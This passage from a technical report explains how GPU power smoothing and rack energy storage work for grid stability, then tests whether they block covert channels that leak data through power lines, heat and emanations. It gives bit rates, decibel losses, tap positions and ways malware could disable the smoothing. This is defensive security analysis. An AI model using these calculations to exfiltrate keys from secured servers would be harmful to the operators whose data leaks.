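Interference rules limit how much radio energy a device may emit at any one frequency above 30 megahertz. A steady clock puts all its energy at one frequency and can easily exceed the limit. Spread-spectrum clocking varies the clock's frequency slightly so that it spends less time at each frequency. Zhan and colleagues found that a nominally 1,000-megahertz signal from NVIDIA's GTX 1650 was spread between 996 and 1,000 megahertz.

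The sweep lowers the peak but leaves the total energy about the same. A receiver that covers the whole 4-megahertz band can collect nearly all of that energy. Zhan and colleagues identified websites from memory clocks that were swept this way.

It affects the other emanations even less. A 0.4% change in frequency alters the 240 watts of switching power in the worked example by about 1 watt, compared with a swing of 221 watts between busy and idle. The operator has no reason to turn the feature off, because doing so would concentrate the signal and make it easier to find, but the feature shouldn't count as protection against a covert channel.

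### Magnetic fields, heat and supply current

ODINI, the magnetic attack that got through a Faraday cage, relied on changes in processor load, so pinning the clock would leave most of its signal. If pinning cut the swing by 18%, as in the A40 example, the field would shrink by about as much. Because the magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, moving the receiver from 1.5 meters to about 1.4 would restore the original strength.

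Pinning does not stop BitWhisper, which sent data between neighboring computers as heat, for the same reason. A pinned processor still warms up when it works and cools when idle. The smaller power swing makes the temperature change slightly less, but the malware can compensate by spending longer on each bit.

Programs can also use heat to communicate within a single chip. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2015 study of thermal covert channels on multicore processors, in which one program heats its core by working hard and a program on another core detects the warmth. Pinning the clock frequency weakens the heating only slightly. Blocking access to the temperature sensors removes the easiest way to receive the message. Pothukuchi and colleagues argue that disguising a processor's power, as Maya does, also hides its temperature, because heat follows power. That is plausible for the slow changes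 Maya can control, but they tested Maya on power readings, not temperature.

Data-center GPUs have similar sensors. Chaudhuri and colleagues read the power and temperature of an A40 about seven times a second while it ran AI models. The power readings differed clearly between models, and the temperature rose faster with larger ones. Their classifiers used two-minute recordings to identify the model's family, with 95% accuracy for language models and 91% for vision models.

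The readings came from software on the server and required no root access. The team assumed that several customers share one GPU, each with a separate portion of its computing power and memory. The sensors still measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings also reflect another's work. NVIDIA told the team that operators should disable these readings for more sensitive uses. Disabling them would protect against this leak better than pinning the clock frequency, because a larger model does more work at any frequency.

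*Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of how GPU workloads can affect electrical equipment, directly tested a covert channel through supply current. The sender varied the GPU's load 200 times a second for a zero and 2,000 times a second for a one, with each bit lasting 10 milliseconds. At that speed, 100 bits a second, a 256-bit key would take about 2.6 seconds to send. The researchers describe the channel only as potentially feasible. Because the message was in the timing of the load, pinning the clock would make the swings somewhat smaller but leave the two rates just as easy to tell apart.

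## How GPU power smoothing and rack energy storage work

Even with its clock pinned, a GPU keeps most of the difference between its busy and idle power. Power smoothing reduces this difference by making the GPU draw extra power when its work needs little and by limiting how fast the draw can change. Rack energy storage uses capacitors or batteries in the rack to even out the power the rack takes from the building, while the GPUs' own draw still varies. Both exist to keep large training runs from disturbing the electricity grid, so engineers design them around the grid's limits.

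### Why a training run's power swings

In a synchronous run, GPUs use nearly their full TDP while they calculate and can fall close to idle power while they exchange results. They also pause when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that training can restart from after a failure.

In a cloud data center, many unrelated programs start and stop at different times, so the total power draw changes slowly. In a training run, the GPUs' power draw rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs in which different racks peaked milliseconds apart, but offsets that small blur only the fastest changes in the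 total.

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of NVIDIA H100 racks during a large training job and found that most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 hertz. A sharp dip that recurs once a second has components at 1, 2, 3 hertz and above, so a component at 3 hertz doesn't require three dips a second. In a trace based on the same recording, Jensen and colleagues found that the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds, or at 0.045 hertz, which is below that range.

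The frequency of the power swings depends on the job. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds would put the main swing at 20 to 40 hertz.

These swings cause two problems for the grid. One is that power demand can change faster than generators, which are heavy machines, can adjust their output. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace from a 40-megawatt cluster whose power draw fell at up to 193.7 megawatts a second after a fault. A modern 200-megawatt gas turbine that balances the grid may be able to change its output by only 0.5 megawatts a second.

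The other problem is resonance. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that fluctuates at one of them can build up a large oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes do on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues describe three such frequency bands.

| Frequency | What can resonate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 hertz | Regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 hertz | Generators in the same plant or in plants close together |
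| 7 to over 100 hertz | Turbine shafts, whose sections twist against one another |

In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off a power oscillation that stopped only when the operator took the plant offline. The source was about 200 megawatts and the event did no serious harm, but a large training job's power swings could be much bigger.

Data centers can also cause power oscillations that are unrelated to their computing. Mughees and colleagues discuss a 14.7-hertz oscillation in Northern Virginia that investigators traced to a single campus. Its frequency matched that of the control loops in the campus's power equipment, so steadier GPUs would probably not have prevented it.

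### What grid operators require

A utility can limit the speed of the swings by setting a ramp rate, the fastest that power may rise or fall, and a dynamic range within which power may change freely. It can also restrict swings within a critical frequency band. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, the band runs from 0.1 to 20 hertz, and swings within it may account for up to 20% of the total harmonic energy. The numbers vary by utility.

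The grid-wide rules of 2026 mostly address a different problem. On May 4, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centers and similar loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says NERC had observed sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations" that left little or no time to respond.

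The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. One is for planners to collect each data center's fastest expected rise and fall in power, in megawatts per minute. None of the actions limits the swings. The companies had to report their progress by August 3, but they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions.

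Since August 1, Texas's grid operator has required large computing loads to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances instead of switching to backup power, which is known as ride-through. NERC's draft standard, CLO-001-1, also covers ride-through, along with modeling and verification. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*, NERC plans to finish its standards by the end of 2026, and they could take effect in 2027 if the federal regulator approves them.

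Smoothing reduces the power swings that a data center imposes on the grid, while ride-through rules govern how the data center responds to grid disturbances. As Mughees and colleagues describe the main rules and drafts of 2026, none requires an operator to smooth a training run. A draft that Alberta's grid operator published in August 2025 comes closer. According to Jensen and colleagues, it limits how much a data center's load may change each second to a fixed share of its contracted capacity.

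For now, therefore, operators mostly settle the use of smoothing with their local utilities. An AI cluster may have the hardware for smoothing but run with it switched off or with a low power floor.

### The GB200's ramp rates, floor and stop delay

NVIDIA introduced programmable power smoothing with its GB200 GPUs. The main settings are a ramp-up rate, a ramp-down rate, a minimum power floor and a stop delay. They work in sequence over the course of a job:

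1. **The job starts.** The GPU's power climbs from idle no faster than the ramp-up rate, in watts per second.
2. **The job runs.** Once the power is above the floor, it can move freely between the floor and the GPU's upper limit.
3. **The work pauses.** The GPU's power controller holds the draw at the floor by burning extra power, and the stop delay begins.
4. **The work resumes or ends.** If work returns before the delay runs out, the power rises from the floor again. Otherwise, it falls to idle at the ramp-down rate.

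An operator can work out the ramp rates from the utility's limit. If the utility allows a job with 50,000 GPUs to change its power draw by 2 megawatts a second, each GPU may change by 40 watts a second. Ardestani and colleagues give the GB200 an upper power limit of 1,200 watts, which is also its TDP. At that rate, a GB200 idling at 20% of TDP, or 240 watts, would need 21 seconds to reach a floor set at 90%.

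The stop delay should be longer than the pauses in normal training. Otherwise, the GPU starts to ramp down during a routine exchange of results and then has to ramp back up slowly, which delays the work. But a delay that is too long wastes power after the job has finished.

Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on GB200s with the floor set to 65% of TDP, using a square-wave program that switches abruptly between heavy and light work. The controls worked in the intended order. The power trace showed the ramp up, the steady phase, the stop delay and the ramp down, with a brief overshoot each time the load jumped. However, with a 65% floor, power can still vary by more than a third of TDP, and a square wave doesn't resemble real training.

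For a more realistic case, the team used Microsoft's power simulator to apply a 90% floor to the recorded H100 trace. The floor removed the deep dips but raised energy use by 10.5%. Because this was a simulation, it is weaker evidence of how the hardware would respond to thousands of quick, irregular dips.

### Why a fifth of the range stays free

The highest power floor that the GB200 accepts is 90% of TDP. A GPU's average power over a second stays within its TDP, but it can exceed the TDP for around 50 milliseconds at a time, and the lowest limit an operator can set for these peaks is 110% of TDP. The power can therefore still vary by 20% of TDP, from 90% to 110%.

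The table shows this for a 1,200-watt GPU and for 50,000 of them, assuming that all of them peak together.

| Power floor | Lowest draw | Range up to TDP | Range up to the 110% peak | 50,000 GPUs, up to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, idle at 20% | 240 watts | 960 watts | 1,080 watts | 54 megawatts |
| 65% of TDP | 780 watts | 420 watts | 540 watts | 27 megawatts |
| 90% of TDP | 1,080 watts | 120 watts | 240 watts | 12 megawatts |

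Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100-megawatt job for which the utility allows swings of only 10 megawatts. GPU smoothing cannot meet that limit if GPU power can still vary by 20%. Even if the GPUs use only 70 of the 100 megawatts, roughly their share in Meta's racks, their power could swing by 14 megawatts.

The utility may see a smaller range, because the rack's power supplies normally absorb the brief overshoots. When they do, only the part between 90% and 100% of TDP reaches the building. This depends on the rack's design, so an operator has to measure it.

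Burning power also wears out the hardware that does it. A counter in the GB200 tracks the feature's remaining life, which depends on how often the feature runs and how much extra energy it burns. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but note that it will take years of real training to see how well the feature lasts.

### Filling the gaps with software

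Software can also keep a GPU busy during pauses and raise the floor above 90%. Firefly, which Choukse and colleagues built, runs a second program on the same GPU as the training job. The second program multiplies matrices when the GPU's activity falls below a set level and stops when the training job resumes. Firefly could raise a GPU's power to its TDP.

Falling GPU activity triggers the filler. A hook in the communication software could trigger it at the wrong moment, because power drops when calculations end, which is not necessarily when communication begins. Using a second useful job as filler would avoid wasting the energy, but the GPU would have to save and restore that job's state at every pause, which takes too long.

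The main difficulty is speed. Firefly has to act every 50 milliseconds to counter a 20-hertz power swing, but the GPU's reliable power readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds. So the team used faster activity counters and processed the data every millisecond, which took a considerable number of processor cores.

The counters also measure activity for the whole GPU, not for each program. While the filler is running, Firefly cannot detect whether the training job has resumed, so the filler has to pause regularly to check. These checks and the shared use of the GPU slow training by up to 5%. Because the two programs share one GPU context, a crash in the filler can also crash the training job.

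Meta chose a simpler design for its 150-megawatt cluster. Ardestani and colleagues considered triggering the filler at the start of each pause, but this would have required large changes to PyTorch, the framework that runs the training. They could not trigger it from power readings because the readings came too slowly. Meta's filler therefore runs all the time and yields the chip when the training job needs it.

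The filler times its own instructions to detect when the training job needs a processor. A GPU consists of many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, and the filler sends each of them a constant stream of matrix calculations. If the calculations take longer than a preset time, the training job must be competing for that processor, and the filler stops using it. The filler works only on numbers in the processor's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, so it takes no cache or main memory from the training job. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%.

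Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a cluster spanning a whole data center region. This is the strongest result so far from a real cluster of this size, but it may apply only to slow swings. Meta logs rack power as one-second averages taken every few seconds, and readings like these would hide a swing of several hertz.

Engineers turn on Meta's filler with a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. This is convenient, but anyone who can edit the job's launch settings can leave the filler off.

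### Capacitors in the GB300 power shelf

NVIDIA's next system, the GB300 NVL72, combines control of the GPUs with energy storage. At the start of a job, a power controller sends the GPUs a low power cap and raises it gradually. During the job, capacitors smooth short swings in power. At the end, a burner inside the GPU keeps drawing constant power while the system waits for work to resume, then tapers off.

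The capacitors are in the power shelves, the units in the rack that convert the building's alternating current to direct current for the servers. They charge when the GPUs need little power and discharge when the GPUs need more. NVIDIA says the capacitors fill about half the volume of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU.

A store of E joules can make up a difference of ΔP watts for E / ΔP seconds. If a GPU drops from 1,200 watts to 240, capacitors with a capacity of 65 joules can absorb the 960-watt difference for 65 / 960 seconds, or about 68 milliseconds. This is close to the limit of about 60 milliseconds that Jensen and colleagues give for the GB300's storage.

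The length of each dip therefore matters more than how often it recurs. If the GPU drops to 240 watts for 50 milliseconds once a second, its average power is 1,152 watts. To hold the supply at that level, the capacitors have to absorb 912 watts during each dip, or 46 joules, which is within their capacity. If the GPU instead spends half of every second at 240 watts, they would have to absorb 240 joules, nearly four times what they hold. The part of the swing they can't absorb then reaches the building unless a power floor fills it.

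NVIDIA tested the new power shelf in a GB200 rack training a language model called Megatron. The old shelf let the GPUs' fluctuations through to the current drawn from the building, while the new one largely removed them from that current and cut peak demand by 30%.

The result probably depends on the workload. The peak can fall by 30% only if the average power is at least 30% below the original peak. If the GPUs in the test had switched between 1,200 and 240 watts, 65 joules would have been enough only for swings faster than about 3.5 hertz, though smaller swings could have been slower. A job with long pauses would benefit less from the capacitors, and the trace that Choukse and colleagues published has most of its energy below 3 hertz.

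The storage smooths only the power the rack draws from outside. Power on the GPU side of the shelf still swings as much as before, and NVIDIA designed the servers and the direct-current wiring inside the rack to tolerate this.

### EasyRider's filter and battery

The GB300's capacitors hold far too little energy to cover power swings that last for seconds. EasyRider, a prototype from Stanford University that sits between the rack and the row's power supply, has two stages. A passive filter made of inductors and capacitors weakens swings faster than about 4 hertz, and a battery handles the slower ones.

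The battery's control circuit follows this equation:

di_B/dt + β × i_B + di_R/dt = 0

Here i_R is the current the rack draws, i_B is the current the circuit adds to balance it, and β sets how quickly the grid takes over. If the rack's current suddenly falls, the battery absorbs the whole difference, so the power drawn from the grid doesn't change at first. With the prototype's β of 0.1 per second, the battery's share then falls to 37% after 10 seconds and 5% after 30. The power drawn from the grid cannot change by more than 10% of the rack's rated power per second.

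The same equation shows how much of a regular swing gets through. For a swing at frequency f, the share that reaches the supply is at most:

share = 1 / √(1 + (2πf / β)²)

| Swing | Frequency | Largest share that reaches the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Every 22 seconds | 0.045 hertz | 33% |
| Every 5 seconds | 0.2 hertz | 8% |
| Once a second | 1 hertz | 1.6% |
| 3 times a second | 3 hertz | 0.5% |
| 20 times a second | 20 hertz | 0.08% |

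The passive filter further reduces the fastest swings. The system works well across the band that worries utilities, but a third of the 22-second swing still gets through. An operator could block more of it by lowering β, but would need a larger battery.

Jensen and colleagues give the minimum size as:

E = αP / (γβ)

P is the rack's rated power, α is the largest share of P by which the draw can change, and γ is the share of the battery's capacity that the operator is willing to use. For a single 1,200-watt GPU whose draw can drop by 80%, with the whole battery in use, E is 9,600 joules, almost 150 times the GB300's 65 joules per GPU. The battery must also be able to absorb or supply the full 960 watts at once.

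The battery's size depends more on that power requirement than on the energy required. The prototype's battery used less than 1% of its capacity while smoothing the load, and such shallow cycles cause little wear. An aging model predicted that the cells would last about 60 years with a measured H100 workload and about a decade with deeper, more frequent swings.

The team tested the prototype on a laboratory load that replayed a training trace. The measured power closely matched the equation's predictions, the ramp stayed within 10% a second, and the swings above 2 hertz stayed below the team's chosen limit. This is good evidence that the circuit works, but the prototype handles only 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack draws more than 100. Jensen and colleagues expect to reach higher power by connecting units in parallel, the way rack power supplies are already connected.

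An analog circuit controls the smoothing, so it does not depend on software. In the version described in *Active Filter Design*, a resistor and a capacitor set β, so nobody can change it remotely. Software only makes small corrections every five seconds to keep the battery about half charged. Without them, the battery slowly drifts toward full or empty, and at either limit it could no longer smooth swings in both directions.

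Jensen and colleagues contrast this with batteries that respond only after a software command. A rack's monitoring system can take up to a second to detect a change in power, and by then much of the change has already reached the grid.

### Batteries for the whole site

An operator can also install one large battery where the site connects to the grid. It smooths the combined power of all the racks and can supply energy for much longer than a rack battery. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists site batteries with ratings from megawatts to hundreds of megawatts and a time scale of minutes to hours. Mughees and colleagues note that these batteries can also respond in under a second, so they might counter some of the slower power swings from training if the operator reserves capacity for it.

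Most data centers already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the servers running when the grid fails. An ordinary UPS isn't designed to smooth power swings that last for seconds. Newer grid-interactive models can support the grid within about 0.5 to 10 seconds.

Choukse and colleagues favor storage in the rack because a site battery leaves the transformers, cables and switchgear inside the site exposed to the full power swings. Racks running a synchronous job all swing at the same time, so combining them doesn't cancel any of the swings. If one rack's storage fails, the total barely changes, whereas the failure of a single site battery could leave every rack without storage at once.

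The table lists the methods in order along the supply path, from the GPU outward.

| Method | Where it acts | What it can smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Filler software | On the GPU | Pauses of any length, if it reacts in time |
| Power floor and ramp limits | On the GPU | Pauses up to the stop delay, and the start and end of a job |
| GB300 capacitors | Where power enters the rack | Full-size dips of up to about 60 milliseconds |
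| EasyRider | Between the rack and the row's supply | Milliseconds to tens of seconds |
| Grid-interactive UPS | In the building's supply | Roughly half a second to minutes |
| Site battery | At the connection to the grid | Mostly minutes to hours |

No single method covers every time scale at a reasonable price. Choukse and colleagues recommend using the GPU's controls to smooth the start and end of a job, because these are rare but would take very large storage to smooth, and using rack storage for the swings in between. The GPU and the storage have to exchange information so that the GPU can take over when the storage is nearly full or empty.

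### What newer racks change

The GB300's main addition is energy storage in its power shelves, and NVIDIA is also making the new shelves available for GB200 racks. An operator therefore can't tell from the GPU model alone whether a rack has capacitors.

NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 draws 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, according to a review by Mughees and colleagues, which doesn't describe how the rack smooths that power. An 80% drop in a 210-kilowatt rack would be 168 kilowatts. If each of the rack's 72 GPUs still had only 65 joules of storage, the capacitors could absorb that drop for about 28 milliseconds, so the new racks would need more storage to match the GB300.

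Jensen and colleagues expect the next generation of high-power racks to carry large batteries for grid failures, and suggest using them for smoothing too. They also suggest replacing the analog control circuit with a digital one that handles both backup and smoothing. The ramp limit would then be a firmware setting, which an attacker might be able to change.

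## Whether smoothing and storage suppress signals in the current draw

A rack that draws constant power sends no message through its supply cable, so equipment that smooths the draw to protect the grid might also block a covert channel. PowerHammer, the power-line malware described earlier, is a useful test of this because its designers measured the signal at two places in a building and on three kinds of computer.

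### What PowerHammer achieved

Guri and colleagues tested a desktop with a four-core Intel processor, a 12-core IBM server and a Raspberry Pi. Their malware switched processor cores between full load and idle thousands of times a second, at one rate for a zero and another for a one. It ran without special privileges. The receiver was a current sensor clamped around the power line and plugged into a laptop's audio input, which could register frequencies up to 24 kilohertz.

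| Position of the clamp | Computer | Bits a second | Share of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's own cable | Desktop | 1,000 | 0% |
| Computer's own cable | Server | 100 | 0% |
| Computer's own cable | Server | 200 | 1% |
| Computer's own cable | Server | 500 | 26% |
| Computer's own cable | Raspberry Pi | 10 | 4.8% |
| Building's electrical panel | Desktop | 3 | 0% |
| Building's electrical panel | Desktop | 5 | 1% |
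| Building's electrical panel | Desktop | 10 | 4.2% |

The malware sent 44-bit packets, each with 32 bits of data, a fixed opening and an error check. At the often-quoted panel rate of 10 bits a second, 4.2% of bits were wrong, so only about 15% of packets would arrive intact. At 3 bits a second, the team saw no errors in three runs of 200 bits, and sending a 256-bit key would take about two minutes.

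Guri and colleagues also report 4,000 bits a second from the desktop using eight signal frequencies instead of two. Their own formulas give a rate of 3,000 and a signal band of 35 kilohertz, which is wider than the receiver could register. The figure of 1,000 bits a second is more reliable.

With all eight of the desktop's processor threads sending, the signal measured only 19 milliamperes, equivalent to about 4 watts at 220 volts, and at the panel it was 0.3 milliamperes or less. The receiver could still detect it because the malware used frequencies with little background noise. Below 5 kilohertz, noise on the cable corrupted more than 25% of the bits, so the cable tests used 5 to 24 kilohertz. At the panel, the quietest band began at 15 kilohertz.

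Three results suggest that it would be harder to send signals from an AI server. Above 12 kilohertz, the server's signal was 15 decibels weaker than the desktop's, or about one-thirtieth of the power. Heavy calculations by other programs greatly increased the error rate. When the malware ran in a virtual machine, it could send signals only up to about 7 kilohertz because the host kept interrupting it.

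The panel tests also took place in a lab with several desktops, network switches, lights and a television. A panel in an AI data hall carries far more current and probably far more noise. The team did not test the server at the panel.

Guri and colleagues considered weakening the signal with power-line filters or random workloads. Filters would help, but most commercial ones are made for higher frequencies, because the US limits on conducted interference start at 150 or 450 kilohertz. A filter at the main panel would also leave the computer's own cable exposed, so every outlet or power supply would need one. Random workloads would interfere with the signal but slow the computer, which could make them unsuitable for real-time systems.

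### What has to be true for smoothing to work

Smoothing and rack storage suppress a signal like PowerHammer's only if all of the following are true:

- The attacker's tap is on the grid side of the smoothing.
- The smoothing works at the frequencies the malware uses.
- The smoothing covers the component that produces the signal.
- The malware cannot change the smoothing or use up its capacity.

Even then, the signal gets weaker without disappearing, and the first thing to work out is how much weaker.

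### How much a power floor weakens the signal

Suppose a GPU idles at 20% of its TDP and malware switches it between idle and full power, a swing of 80%. The GB200's highest floor, 90%, cuts this to 20%, counting the brief peaks above TDP. Signal power depends on the square of the swing:

loss = 20 × log₁₀(80 / 20) ≈ 12 decibels

The signal keeps one-sixteenth of its power. If the rack's power supplies absorb the peaks in current draw, only a 10% swing remains and the loss is 18 decibels.

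Malware can make up for a loss of 12 decibels by sending each bit 16 times. A key that took 26 seconds at 10 bits a second would then take about seven minutes. PowerHammer provides a rough check on this estimate. The server's signal was 15 decibels weaker than the desktop's, and its error-free bit rate was a tenth as high.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector to help an outside inspector tell whether a data center is training a model, and tested it in simulations. The detector looks for the regular rise and fall of a training run in five minutes of readings from the site's power meter. A filter that removed half of the swing at one frequency hardly affected it. When a filter removed 90 to 100% of the swing near the training frequency, the detector still found about half of the runs.

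The floor also holds only while a job is running and until the stop delay expires. Malware on an otherwise idle GPU could let the power fall to idle and then raise it again, within the ramp limits. At the ramp rate in the earlier example, the climb to a 90% floor and the descent each take 21 seconds. At one bit per full cycle, a key would leak in about three hours, plus the stop delays. This method suits a GPU that nobody is using, because in a synchronous run it would stall every other GPU.

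### How slow a swing the capacitors can flatten

The capacitors in the GB300's power shelves store 65 joules per GPU. Consider a GPU that spends half of each cycle at 300 watts and half at 1,000. Its average draw is 650 watts, so the capacitors have to absorb 350 watts for half the cycle and return 350 watts for the other half. At f cycles a second, each half lasts 1/(2f) seconds:

350 / (2f) = 65, so f ≈ 2.7 hertz

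Without losses, the capacitors could completely flatten only swings faster than 2.7 hertz. Flattening a 1-hertz swing would take 175 joules. If the controller spread the capacitors' 65 joules evenly over each half-cycle, that swing would fall from 700 watts to 440, a loss of 4 decibels. At 0.1 hertz, the same method would leave 96% of the swing.

These figures apply when every GPU in the rack varies its power draw in unison. If only one of the 72 GPUs varies its draw and the shelves share their storage, 4,680 joules are available to smooth that GPU's draw. The limit then drops to about 0.04 hertz, or 0.15 hertz if all four GPUs in one server vary together.

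Rack storage could therefore hide a signal from one infected server much better than a signal from a whole infected rack. However, 700 watts is less than 1% of the draw of a rack that uses over 100 kilowatts. NVIDIA built the capacitors to absorb large power swings, and its published results do not show whether the controller reacts to a change this small.

### From slow swings to switching noise

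Utilities care about slow swings in power draw, and the example specification from Choukse and colleagues stops at 20 hertz. Power-line filters are built to meet interference limits that start at 150 kilohertz or higher. PowerHammer's whole band lies between 20 hertz and 150 kilohertz.

Ordinary power equipment does some smoothing in that gap. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models how workload swings pass through a server's power supply and a UPS that converts all of its power to direct current and back. The last column of the table applies that paper's formula and settings. The other columns use the 90% floor, the 300-to-1,000-watt example, and the published response of EasyRider, the Stanford prototype with a filter and a battery.

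| Frequency of the swing | Left by a 90% floor | Left by GB300 capacitors | Left by EasyRider | Left by an ordinary supply and UPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hertz | 25% | 96% | 16% | 100% |
| 1 hertz | 25% | 63% | 1.6% | 101% |
| 10 hertz | 25% | near zero in theory | under 0.2% | 124% |
| 100 hertz | unknown | near zero in theory | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 hertz | unknown | unknown | under 0.1% | 0.07% |

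A sender that signals below 1 hertz keeps most of its signal unless the rack has a battery or a high minimum power draw. Limiting the ramp rate slows the sender, but the power draw can still make its full swing if the sender allows enough time for each change.

Added smoothing protects the band from 1 to 20 hertz best, because utilities set their limits there. Without it, the band has almost no protection. The control loops in ordinary power supplies and UPS units let power swings at these frequencies through and, in the model, enlarge them by about a quarter at 10 hertz.

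GPUs can still vary their power draw at frequencies from 20 hertz to 5 kilohertz. *Bit2Watt* reports that a program with no special privileges varied an A100's draw by 135 watts, 5,000 times a second, and an RTX 4090's by 248 watts, 6,000 times a second. The researchers measured this on the 12-volt lines inside the computer, before the power supply could smooth it. Alexakis and colleagues found that a different GPU followed their program's pattern well only below about 2 hertz and not at all above 5 hertz. The results probably differ because their program controlled the GPU less tightly.

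A receiver outside the server has more trouble reading the signal in this band because the power supply removes much of it and, in PowerHammer's tests, the cable was noisiest below 5 kilohertz. A covert channel is possible here, but neither set of GPU measurements shows that the signal would be readable on the building's wiring.

PowerHammer operated between 5 and 24 kilohertz. The capacitors can store enough energy to smooth such fast swings, since absorbing 350 watts for half a cycle at 10 kilohertz takes less than 0.02 joules. But a filter has to be almost perfect to block the signal. The desktop's own power supply also contained capacitors, and the 4 watts that got through were enough to carry the signal.

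Real power supplies may also pass more of a signal than the model predicts. In the model, a server's supply passes about 0.5% of a swing at 10 kilohertz. If the desktop's supply had passed the same share, the desktop's draw would have had to swing by over 800 watts to produce the 4-watt signal, but the supply could deliver only 300.

EasyRider is the most promising design at these frequencies. According to Jensen and colleagues, its passive filter alone cuts a swing at 1,000 hertz about a thousandfold (60 decibels), and it should cut faster swings at least as much. PowerHammer's signal was only about 13 decibels above the noise at its quietest frequencies, and it had to be 8 to 11 decibels above the noise to be reliable. A sender at 1,000 bits a second that relied on repetition alone would have to send each bit a million times to make up for a 60-decibel loss, so sending a key would take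 three days.

Above 20 kilohertz, the power supply itself can produce the signal. A supply switches its current on and off tens of thousands of times a second or more, which puts small ripples on the building's wiring. Malware can signal by changing the size of these ripples, as in the experiment by Shao and colleagues described earlier.

The ripples are fast, but the message in them was slow, at about 33 milliseconds per bit. Storage can hide the message only if it is between the switching circuit and the processors, because the circuit then handles nearly constant power and the ripples stay the same size. The GB300's capacitors probably work this way for swings faster than about 2.7 hertz, since they are inside the power supply and flatten the current it draws.

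A battery at the edge of the site does not remove the ripples from the wiring inside the building. EasyRider is also upstream of the rack's converters, but its passive filter should weaken the ripples they produce. Jensen and colleagues included the filter partly to remove switching noise from EasyRider's own circuits.

### Processors that GPU floors do not cover

PowerHammer sent its signal from the CPU. A GPU power floor responds only to the GPU's own power, so it does not compensate when the CPU or another part of the server draws more or less.

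According to Choukse and colleagues, GPUs account for over 50% of a GB200 server's provisioned power. In Meta's racks, GPUs use 70% of the power. At that share, a 100-kilowatt rack would use the other 30 kilowatts for CPUs, memory, network equipment and other parts that no power floor controls. That is far more than the signal of about 4 watts that PowerHammer needed.

The CPU is also a convenient place for malware during a training run. Guri and colleagues designed their sender to run on idle cores so that it would not disturb other programs. On a GPU server with idle CPU cores, such a sender might not slow the training job, whereas varying the load on one GPU would hold up all the others.

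GPU smoothing could make a CPU's signal easier to read. Power swings in an unsmoothed training run add noise to the rack's current, and a power floor removes much of that noise while leaving the CPU's signal at full strength. How much this helps the attacker depends on how much of the noise falls within the CPU's signal band, which none of the studies discussed here measured.

Storage in the power shelf does not have this weakness, because the shelf supplies the whole rack and its capacitors respond to the total draw, whichever chip causes it. But many servers that hold encryption keys or schedule jobs contain no GPUs and may be in ordinary racks without any smoothing. An operator would have to add filters or storage to those racks specifically for security.

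### Taps at the server, the rack and the site

A tap inside the rack, between the power shelf and a server, bypasses the capacitors. Only a control on the chip, such as a power floor, reduces the swings at that point. An attacker would need to put the tap inside the rack, perhaps by tampering with the rack before delivery.

A clamp at the rack's input measures the current after both the GPUs' power floors and the power shelf's energy storage have acted on it, so the argument for suppression is strongest there. But the clamp is also close enough to the source that other racks add little noise.

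Storage that smooths the power draw can leak the message through its own cable, because a battery has to charge and discharge in step with a swing to flatten it. Kimpson and colleagues note that storage installed for the grid could hide training from an outside verifier's power meter, and suggest that the verifier meter the storage directly. An attacker could likewise meter a rack battery if its cable is accessible. The GB300's capacitors are safer in this respect because they are inside the power supply.

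At the building's panel or the site's grid connection, a single server's signal is mixed with the power draw of all the other equipment. In a model by Alexakis and colleagues, a data center's total power swung by 12% even though its many training jobs ran at unrelated frequencies between 0.5 and 5 hertz. For a 100-megawatt site, that is 12 megawatts, about 3,000 times the swing of one unsmoothed four-GPU server. To be detected there, the server would have to use a frequency with less noise or repeat its message many times.

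The situation is very different if the malware controls a whole training job. The table assumes GPUs that have a TDP of 1,200 watts, idle at 20% of that, and raise and lower their power draw in unison.

| Sender | Swing without smoothing | Swing with a 90% floor |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 960 watts | 240 watts |
| Server with four GPUs | 3.8 kilowatts | 0.96 kilowatts |
| Rack with 72 GPUs | 69 kilowatts | 17 kilowatts |
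| Job on 50,000 GPUs | 48 megawatts | 12 megawatts |

The smoothed job's power draw still swings 12,500 times as much as that of a single GPU without smoothing. Infecting a whole job is plausible because every server usually loads the same training software. Training already produces the swings, so malware in that software could send data by slightly changing their timing. A power floor makes the swings smaller but doesn't hide when they occur.

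Reading such a signal might not take expensive equipment. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two meter readings a second were enough to follow a training run's rhythm as it drifted. Detecting the rhythm is easier than reading a message from it, but the meter could be at the site's input, outside the secured hall.

### Changing or exhausting the smoothing

Malware with root access can switch off a GPU's power floor unless the operator has locked it, and malware that can edit a job's launch settings can disable Meta's filler.

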